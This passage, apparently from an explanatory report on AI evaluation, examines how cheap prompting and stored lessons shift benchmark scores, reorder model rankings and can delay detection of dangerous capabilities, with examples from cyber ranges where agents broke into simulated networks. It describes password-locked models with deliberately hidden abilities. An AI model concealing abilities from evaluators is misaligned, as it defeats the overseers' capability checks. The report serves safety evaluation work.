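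The tie slightly overstates how well the simple search did. Its first run on HoVer did badly, so the comparison uses a run with about 11 times as many attempts. With the first run, the search's average would have been 1.5 points lower. The results also come from single runs. Still, most of GEPA's gain over the original prompt doesn't seem to need reflection, which fits Zhou and Cheng's finding that a blind search can do fairly well.

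Output format and length are harder to separate, because one edit can change both. Han and Kim (2026) studied a different question in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* Their starting prompt asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer in JSON, cite its sources, keep the answer short and say when the text held no answer. Three optimisers, including GEPA, then rewrote the prompt to raise accuracy alone. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

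On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but violations of the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 points. By the preregistered criterion, the optimisers had damaged unscored requirements, but a later analysis found that 98% of the new citation violations came from responses cut off at the experiment's 200-token limit. The new prompts made the model reason in writing before it answered, so many responses reached the limit before the JSON began, and the marking rule counted each of them as breaking every requirement.

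Han and Kim then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens with the same prompts. The cut-off responses disappeared, and violations of the citation, length and no-answer rules returned to about their original level or below. Only violations of the rule to output nothing but JSON remained above their original level, because many responses opened with reasoning.

The higher limit also changed which optimiser looked best. MIPROv2 went from last place, with 40.6% accuracy, to first, with 63.9%. The original prompt stayed at 19.3% because its answers were already short. Much of the optimisers' gain may therefore come from letting the model think in writing, which a single added sentence might have achieved. Han and Kim didn't test that separately.

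Extra effort is a less likely explanation for the AIME gains, because the Tencent researchers found that their model called its code tool less often as its library improved. But they don't report how many tokens it used per problem without lessons, so the comparison is incomplete.

Leakage can also produce a large gain. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let an optimiser see the test questions, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the questions. They also searched the 19 prompts from their normal runs for eight-word sequences copied from the benchmarks. Sixteen prompts contained none, and the other three contained only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template. Such a search can't catch a paraphrase. It also can't show whether a model saw the test during its original training, so a newly written exam is the better check.

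### EdgeBench's matched comparison

Song and colleagues recommend comparing an agent that learns with one that simply retries. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) made this comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 long tasks in areas such as science and software engineering. In one condition, the agent worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its files, notes and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted.

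The continuous agent scored 43.0 and the restarted one 36.1. Both had 12 hours in total, so the 6.9-point difference can't come from extra time or more chances to get lucky. Comparing the continuous agent with a single two-hour attempt would not have separated those two effects from the benefit of working without restarts.

The result is stronger evidence for learning from experience in general than for written lessons. The continuous agent also kept its half-finished work, while the restarted one had to rebuild everything six times. Restarting the agent with only its notes would isolate the value of the lessons. The two agents may also have used different numbers of tokens, even though they ran for the same number of hours.

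The $18 library could be tested more strictly in the same way. The same money would pay for 15 more attempts at each of the 60 AIME problems, so the library could be compared with giving the model no lessons, letting it make those extra attempts and submitting its most common answer to each problem. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* doesn't include this comparison among its AIME results. Voting might well win on a single sitting of both exams, but it would cost another $18 each time, while the library is reusable.

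## What does a cheap gain say about the reliability of evaluation scores?

If a gain from stored lessons holds up on fresh problems at the same budget and isn't a formatting trick, then the original score underestimated what the model can do with a better prompt. Extra attempts wouldn't have exposed the error, because running a model 32 times or more per problem with a bare prompt only measures more precisely how well it does with that prompt.

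How to interpret the error depends partly on what the lessons did. They may have helped the model succeed more often at a task it could already do. Or they may have supplied something the model lacked, in which case the score without the lessons was accurate for the model alone, and the score with them describes the model plus the lessons.

### Revealed or added ability

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask the same question about further training. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it extends the set. Without the word "practically", the set would include almost any answer, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability.

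Some behaviours appear in ordinary use. Others are rare but appear if someone samples enough attempts, and Li and Liu say these lie in the tail. Others lie behind a barrier, meaning they need a chain of unlikely steps, such as a long plan or a series of tool calls.

Making a tail behaviour more common can produce a very large gain. In Li and Liu's idealised account, reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour shifts the odds between a good approach a and a bad approach b like this:

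log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here p₀ and q are the probabilities before and after training, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the model uses the good approach 5% of the time and the bad one 95%. The first term on the right is then about −2.9. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.17, the second term is about 5.9 and the good approach rises to 95%, so the score could rise by 90 points without the model learning any new approach.

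Prompts don't obey this formula, but a lesson can shift the odds in a similar way. A tester can check for this by first running the model many times without the lesson. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts and a 96% chance in 64. A few successes without the lesson are good evidence that the model already had the ability, as long as guessing rarely works. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 32 attempts.

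A run of failures is hard to interpret because a model can fail a long task repeatedly even when it is able to do every step. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. A reminder that raises each step to 90% lifts the success rate to 35%. A tester who saw no successes in 100 attempts without the reminder might wrongly conclude that the reminder created the ability.

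A gain is stronger evidence that a model already had an ability when the added material could not have taught it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) hid abilities behind a password, as *The Elicitation Game* did. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully restored a hidden ability, and it could also restore other hidden abilities, even ones with a different password. Demonstrations of one skill can't teach an unrelated one, so those other abilities must have been in the weights already. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation, but for fine-tuning rather than prompts.

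### A reminder, a hidden limit and a recipe

Suppose a model is asked how long a pump that moves 3 litres a minute takes to empty a tank of 0.9 cubic metres. It divides 0.9 by 3 and answers 0.3 minutes. When the prompt includes the lesson "check that all quantities use the same units", it converts the volume to 900 litres and correctly answers five hours. The lesson doesn't include the number of litres in a cubic metre or the way to set up the division, so the model must already have been able to supply both. A tester who saw only the first answer and reported that the model couldn't solve such problems would have been wrong.

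Suppose an agent has to count a customer's orders, and the shop's software returns at most 50 orders per request with no sign that there is a limit. The agent has a written lesson to keep requesting more orders until none come back. It couldn't have worked out the limit in advance by reasoning, so the lesson adds a fact. But the agent may have written the lesson itself, after noticing that a suspicious number of customers had exactly 50 orders. In that case, it was already able to discover the limit but lacked practice with this software.

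Agrawal and colleagues report a real case in which the gain seems closer to added knowledge. They had GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used its vector units, which process many numbers at once. With up to ten rounds of correction, the average was 4.25%. GEPA then rewrote the prompt using feedback that could include passages from technical manuals, chosen to match the errors in each attempt. One of the resulting prompts raised the average to 26.85%, although the model had no access to the manuals during the test. When the model could look things up in the manuals but used no GEPA prompt, the average was only 16.33%, so the facts alone probably don't explain all of the gain. GEPA also developed its prompts on the same programming tasks used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

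Whether even a full solution recipe adds to a model's ability depends on who wrote the recipe. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For example, 7, 7, 8 and 11 give 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 of these puzzles and let it keep notes from one to the next. Its score rose from 10% to 99%. Early in the test, the model itself wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and it reused the program on later puzzles. With similar instructions but an empty memory, it scored 19%.

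With the program in its prompt, the model only has to copy it and fill in four numbers. But GPT-4o had found the program without an answer key, so it could already solve the puzzle by programming, though it rarely did. If a tester had written the program instead, the prompt and the score could have been identical, but the 99% would be evidence of little more than an ability to copy and run code. To tell whether a lesson revealed an ability or added one, a tester therefore has to know where the lesson came from as well as its text.

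### What could a user achieve?

If the question is what a user could do with a model, it mostly doesn't matter whether an ability came from the weights or from the notes, because the user gets the same result. It matters more whether the user can get the notes. Anyone can write a reminder about units. Finding the shop's hidden limit takes some practice runs, and GPT-4o produced its own puzzle solver within a single test. A method that took a specialist years to develop is harder to get, at least until the specialist publishes it.

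A very complete recipe raises another problem, which is that its owner may not need the model. The model's contribution is

P(success with the notes and the model) − P(success with the notes alone).

If a user succeeds 90% of the time with the model and a recipe, and 85% with the recipe alone, the model adds 5 percentage points, even though its test score with the recipe may be close to 100%. If the prompt instead contains only a reminder about units, and the user succeeds 90% of the time with the model but 10% without it, the model adds 80 points. A test that puts expert instructions in the prompt can therefore exaggerate how much the model helps.

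The distinction also matters when someone uses a score to predict performance on other tasks. A habit of checking units should help with most physics problems, but knowing about the 50-order limit helps only with that shop's software, and the puzzle solver is useless for almost anything except the Game of 24. The distinction matters, too, to researchers who want to know what a particular training run put into the weights.

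### How far one model's score can move

GEPA's adversarial search found a prompt containing irrelevant trivia that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model made five attempts at each of 30 problems with each prompt, so its correct answers fell from 114 to 15. Both prompts asked for the final answer in the same format, so Agrawal and colleagues attribute the copied placeholders to the combination of the trivia and the strict format. An evaluator who saw only the 10% would conclude that GPT-5 Mini was bad at competition maths, but reading a handful of the responses would have exposed the problem. Because the search was designed to lower the score, the result shows how badly a prompt can fail, not how much careless wording usually lowers a score.

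Ordinary differences in wording can matter much less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that four widely used sets of test code all differ in how they present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks prompts typically have a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple question-and-answer tests.

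Agents are more sensitive to their set-up. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The API used to reach the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference between its own API and a standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user. Some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off answers, which a tester could easily mistake for the model's failures.

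Prompts borrowed from another model move scores unevenly. The ones that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B, which raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, did most of their work on one benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, original prompt | With prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 27.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 11.5 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 3.3 |
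| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 2.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 1.1 |

Without HotpotQA, the average gain is 5.3 points. The AIME gain equals one problem in 30. The largest gains were on tasks where the prompt could explain a particular procedure, such as how to search for a missing document or keep private details out of a request, while the maths scores barely changed. Prompts don't always transfer, as the chess benchmark showed, but when one does, it can make older scores out of date for models its inventor never tested.

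### When rankings reverse

Comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores only if the models get equally good elicitation. In that case, a poor prompt could hold every model back equally and leave the comparison fair.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A scores 70% with a bare prompt and model B scores 66%. After $20 worth of practice each, A scores 79% and B scores 75%, so A leads by 4 points either way. If B's developer builds a library for B but runs A with the bare prompt, the published results will be 75% for B and 70% for A. Both scores are accurate, but B appears to be the better model only because A was tested without the practice.

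If only the trailing model gets a gain from prompting, it overtakes the leader whenever the gain is larger than the lead. When the top models are 2 or 3 points apart, many of the gains described so far would be enough. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found this effect on a public leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or compare it. Contributors to the leaderboard can choose their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults produced meaningful changes in rank.

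Using the same prompt for every model doesn't guarantee equal elicitation either, because it may suit some models better than others. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Under each model's best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven. These are four of the pairs that switched places, with scores in percent:

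| Benchmark | Models | Standard prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0, 81.1 | 84.2, 90.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1, 76.3 | 78.4, 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 4B | 64.7, 44.9 | 68.5, 68.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0, 21.0 | 34.7, 35.3 |

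The standard prompt didn't ask for written reasoning. This hardly affected o3 Mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before it answers, but it lowered the other models' scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two automatic optimisers that also added worked examples raised the average by only another 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from a simple, well-known request.

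Some of these reversals are too close to call. A model's best prompt is the one with the highest of five test scores, so the winner's curse applies here too. Claude's 2.2-point lead on MMLU-Pro is within the margin of error, and its lead on MedCalc-Bench is effectively a tie. GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead on GSM8K is more convincing. The gaps that disappeared are probably more informative than the new ranking. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3 4B was 20 points behind a model about 18 times its size, and better prompts closed the gap.

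*Optimization before Evaluation* measured how much rankings changed when researchers tuned the instructions separately for each of five models. They used Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The rank correlation equals 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. Over eight tasks, it averaged 0.23. Five models make ten pairs, so on average about six pairs kept their order and four switched. Two unrelated rankings would average five and five. The ranking hardly changed on a task that involves sorting requests to a digital assistant, where the correlation was 0.95. On GSM8K, where it was 0.11, an open model with 8 billion weights finished first after tuning, ahead of three closed models and a much larger open one.

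These results probably overstate how much rankings depend on elicitation, because the researchers ran each prompt search only once, and chance alone will reorder models with nearly the same score. All five models also date from 2024.

### Prompts beside other kinds of elicitation

An early attempt to measure elicitation found that the developer's work before release mattered more than what an outside tester could add. In 2024, METR ran agents based on several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, simple hacking and research questions. A basic agent solved about 5% of the tasks with the raw model and about 30% with a version that OpenAI had trained further. The gain was 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

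METR's own improvements to the agent included better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. Together they raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once it has been competently trained for this kind of work, though it had tried only some of the available techniques. Two popular agent programs also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a tester could lose a good part of a model's score just by choosing the wrong program.

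The agents in that study stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can benefit from far larger budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets than usual for private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

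AISI found that each doubling of the budget b raised the success rate by about the same number of points, or roughly

success rate ≈ a + k log₂ b,

where a and k are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Going from 10 to 50 million tokens is 2.3 doublings. If the trend continued, the next increase of the same size would take 250 million tokens per attempt, at about five times the cost. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones. AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise estimates, and that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

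Gains from lessons and from a larger budget may overlap. An agent with enough time could discover the shop's 50-order limit during the test, and a note about the limit would give it the same information. If lessons alone add 5 points and a larger budget alone adds 8, using both may not add 13.

### Scores without their settings

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know how the tester ran the model, and they usually don't. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education, and obtained readable full texts for about a quarter of them. Of these, 71.9% described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools disclosed whether it had access to any. Of the 3,052 papers that they could check for every applicable setting, 36 (1.18%) disclosed them all. That share rose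 from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for 2026.

A missing detail doesn't prove that the researchers elicited the model badly, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the studies to check. They also used a language model to read the papers, so some of the counts will be slightly off. But small shortfalls can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine choices kept 95% of the achievable score, together they would keep only 63%. This assumes that the choices act independently, which is unrealistic because a good scaffold can make up for a poor prompt.

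Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Without a date, a reader can't tell whether the researchers ignored a method such as GEPA or finished their tests before it existed.

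## How can cheap gains change when a dangerous capability is detected?

A capability threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model reaches it. Cheap prompt-level gains could make testers notice late, by the following argument:

1. Developers add safeguards once a model's measured score reaches the threshold.
2. The measured score understates what the model can do with cheap elicitation that the testers didn't try.
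3. Other people can apply that elicitation after the model's release.
4. The model can therefore be past the threshold for some of its users while its measured score is still below it.

These conditions must all hold for the same ability. A library of maths lessons doesn't make a model better at breaking into networks. The testers must also have elicited less of the ability than users can, which isn't always the case.

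Developers sometimes act before a score crosses a line. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because of preliminary tests, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. OpenAI had placed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Because the caution over Astra started from test results, OpenAI might have had the same doubts about Sol if a low-effort prompting method could have raised Sol's results a lot.

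### The margin and the delay

Let S be the measured score, T the threshold and m the safety margin, an allowance for ability that later elicitation may reveal. A cautious developer acts when

S + m ≥ T.

With a threshold of 60% and a margin of 5 points, the safeguards start at a measured score of 55%. If the elicitation gap g is larger than the margin, and scores rise by r points a month, the safeguards come late by

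delay = (g − m) / r,

or g / r if there is no margin. A 5-point gap with no margin costs two and a half months when scores rise by 2 points a month. The formula assumes that progress is steady and that the gap stays the same size, and both are simplifications.

A percentage score is awkward for this purpose because going from 90% to 95% may take much more or much less progress than going from 50% to 55%. A scale on which equal steps take about equal time would be better.

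### A worked example in hours of human work

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by working on its own. It includes a score of roughly this kind. Testers sort the tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 has tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level has tasks four times as long. The testers average the success rates within each level, add up the averages to get L, and convert the sum to a time horizon in hours:

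H = 4^L / 60.

At this horizon, an agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. The middle column below is one of METR's own illustrations, and the right-hand column adds five points at each of five levels:

| Length of task for a person | Success rate | With five more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 99% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 85% |
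| 1–4 hours | 50% | 55% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 15% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 5% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 0% |
| L | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| H | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours |

Five gains of 0.05 raise the level L by 0.25. Each whole level multiplies the horizon H by 4, so a quarter of a level multiplies it by 4^0.25, or about 1.41. This 41% increase is half a doubling on a log scale.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a horizon of 2 hours. The model's measured horizon is 1.7 hours, which is below the threshold, but a user with the better prompt can reach 2.4 hours. With a margin of 0.25 levels, the developer would have acted at a measured 1.4 hours.

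How long half a doubling takes depends on how fast horizons grow. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Half a doubling takes about 65 days at the slower rate and 44 at the faster one, so the measured score would reach the threshold six to nine weeks late.

Progress may have sped up since then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. At twice the 89-day rate, the delay would shrink to about three weeks. A shorter delay isn't necessarily safer, because safeguards may take just as long to build as before while the models improve faster.

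### How much weight can the example bear?

The five points are an assumption. They are close to Training-Free GRPO's largest gain on AIME, but no study of these methods has shown such a gain on METR's tasks.

The five levels are also unlikely to gain equally. Training-Free GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it could not learn from week-long tasks that the model never completes. On the short tasks, the model has almost no room to improve. If only the levels at 80%, 50% and 10% gained five points each, L would rise by 0.15 and H by 23%, and the delay would be about four to six weeks.

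The conversion also mixes two methods, because METR's doubling times come from a newer one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of a task, then finding the length at which that chance is 50%. The same gains may change the two kinds of horizon by different amounts. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. For models near that limit, a gap of 41% would be hard to detect.

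Real changes of set-up have sometimes moved horizons by this much. When METR switched to different testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old software and the new. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, and GPT-4o had horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher with the old software, and METR thinks the old software's scaffold probably drew out slightly more ability. But on a larger set of tasks the difference nearly vanished, and o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

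Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in these estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of how to treat failed attempts can therefore matter about as much as the hypothetical prompt. In the delay formula, the rate of progress is probably more certain than the size of the gap, which none of these studies measured on dangerous tasks.

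### Gains found after release

The worry that people will improve a model after its developer has tested it is older than stored lessons. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, web browsers and programs that choose among many answers. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they asked how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as an ordinary model trained with C′, then

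compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Most of the techniques examined had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Giving the model a few solved examples improved its results on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, though the gain was smaller on other tests. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Neither technique needed further training, although step-by-step answers took about ten times as much compute to produce. Techniques that did need fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute for it.

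A gain in compute can also be converted into time. If we assume that the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain would put a model log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.7 years ahead, or about eight months. A twentyfold gain would put it almost 16 months ahead. Delays of this size would be far more serious than delays of six to nine weeks.

They are probably too long for a new prompting method today. The models in the review had to be prompted to reason step by step, but developers now train models to do it, so a current score usually includes that gain already. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's results and have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute, because extra training tends to help with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator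 helps with arithmetic. They still thought the gains large enough to justify a "safety buffer" (the margin m), meaning protective measures that start below the level considered dangerous.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, update this argument in *Position*. They use the term non-model gains for improvements that don't depend on advances in the underlying model. Inference gains come from spending more compute on each task, as in the token-budget study of hacking tasks. Systems gains come from what someone builds around the model, including tools, scaffolds and elaborate contexts. Asset gains come from something the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

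Stored lessons are a systems gain, but they can also be an asset. For example, if an intelligence agency had its AI agents practise on a secret copy of a rival's network, no outside tester could reproduce the lessons they stored.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release may become structurally inadequate for finding what a model can do. Developers try to anticipate later improvements, but they have one testing team and a deadline, while many users have years to find them. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, or a list of 48 lessons short enough to email, anyone can copy it.

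Outsiders have gotten more out of released models. The clearest case with scores is Project Naptime, in which Google researchers greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on exploiting buffer overflows, a potentially dangerous skill. That gain came from tools and a scaffold, not from lessons. Goemans and colleagues cite a successor, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, as the first language-model agent to discover a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. They cite the company Poetiq in arguing that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release.

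Ordinary users have gained too. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people worked for up to eight hours on hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The harder challenges were very difficult both for novices and for technical users, some of whom had a background in security. With agent software that anyone can install, people without such expertise can now solve all of those challenges. The models also improved over the same period, so the gain isn't due to the agent software alone. RAND adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attacks alone doesn't measure.

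### Why open weights raise the stakes

When a company runs a model on its own servers, the delay in detecting a dangerous ability can end as soon as someone retests the model. If a new method draws out such an ability, the company can block the relevant requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. It can still do so if the method goes unnoticed for weeks, though some harm may already have happened by then.

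Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall them, monitor the copies or add a filter to them. Any method invented later can be used on the version released today. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it to remove its refusal training. Under METR's protocol, developers deciding whether to release weights should account for the fine-tuning that others might do.

The margin m for a closed model therefore has to cover what outsiders might find before the next test, while the margin for an open model has to cover what they might find for as long as the model remains worth using. If new methods added 2 points a year to scores on some dangerous skill, a closed model retested every six months would need a margin of 1 point for these gains, and an open model in use for four years would need 8. The real numbers are unknown, and the gains would probably shrink as people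 used up the easy ideas.

Non-model gains also reduce the need for the strongest closed models. Goemans and colleagues note that the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who can get the same result from an open model by using more tokens doesn't need to bypass a closed model's safeguards.

Time helps defenders in some areas. By the time someone finds a clever way to use a two-year-old open model for hacking, defenders may have used much better models to fix the flaws it could have exploited. Help with making a pathogen is different, because the human body can't be updated like software.

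### When the model itself makes the difference

A model's abilities limit what a prompt can achieve, and the best recent evidence that the model matters comes from a hacking test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find.

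*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building and securing the range, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

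The test conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, no security team was watching, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a capability test, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

No prompt-level gain on maths comes close to going from never succeeding to always succeeding. Someone who wanted to break into Zero Energy in late 2026 would have done much better to switch from Sol to Astra than to write lessons for Sol. But the comparison doesn't show how close Sol was to succeeding. An attack on a network is a long sequence of steps, so a library of lessons that made each step a little more reliable could matter a lot, even if every run without it had failed.

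Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses graded tests, which show the size of the jump more clearly. On FrontierCyber, where models look for new flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

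With jumps like these between models, a weaker prompt either delays detection until the next model is tested or causes no delay. Suppose one model scores 27% and the next scores 59%, a better prompt would add 5 points to the older model's score, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the two scores. The probability that the threshold falls within those 5 points is 5/32, or about 16%. In that case, the older model is already dangerous, and the testers won't know until they test the new one. In the other 84% of cases, there is no delay because the older model is below the threshold even with the better prompt.

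If J is the jump between models and the releases are t months apart, the average delay is (g / J) × t. Since J / t is the rate of progress r, this again equals g / r. But an average delay of two weeks may come from a small chance of a delay of several months. For the medium challenges, where the jump was only 15 points, that chance would be one in three.

Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known scaffold gains came from models at or near the frontier, so the model is still the main constraint. But they argue that cheap gains let more people reach a given level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the best model. They also think better models can gain more from a complex scaffold. If so, a new model and a good library may together raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains, and a margin testers measured on the old model would be too small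 for the new one.

### Is unused ability building up?

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether models have a growing number of abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, which they call an elicitation overhang. Those who thought so pointed out that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release. Companies then moved on to new models faster than anyone could study the old ones. If this is still happening, a model could be far past a red line before any test shows that it has crossed it. On this view, evaluators can be confident in a low score only if they are better at elicitation than all the researchers who will work on the problem over the next few years.

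The sceptics thought that the overhang had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning already rewards a model for using whatever abilities help it succeed, so a well-trained model should have few unused abilities left on tasks like those in its training, at least with a similar budget per task. They cited METR's experience with GPT-4, when OpenAI's further training helped far more than METR's improvements to the agent. An evaluator who wanted a better score could have gained more by waiting six months for the next model than by improving the agent.

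One of the sceptics conceded that spending vastly more compute on each task might produce results that ordinary use would reach 6 to 12 months later, though at a much higher price. The sceptic also conceded that a decent amount of elicitation might make models much more helpful for biological weapons, in which case open-weight models are more dangerous than they seem.

The main disagreement was over messy work that is hard to mark. The sceptics suggested limiting the error there by assuming that, with good elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it does on the tidy ones in its training. This is a useful rule of thumb for setting a safety margin, but the margin could have to be very large. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's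 staff considered useful. We can't tell from the scores whether the models lack the judgement or nobody has found out how to elicit it.

Results from 2026 partly support both sides. Better management of stored lessons did little for the GPT-6 models' machine-learning research, as the sceptics would expect for work so close to what developers train on. But GPT-6 Astra improved a lot with practice in games with strange hidden rules. Overhang may therefore be small on familiar tasks and fairly large wherever success depends on learning the details of a particular system. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is probably more like the games.

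### From maths problems to dangerous tasks

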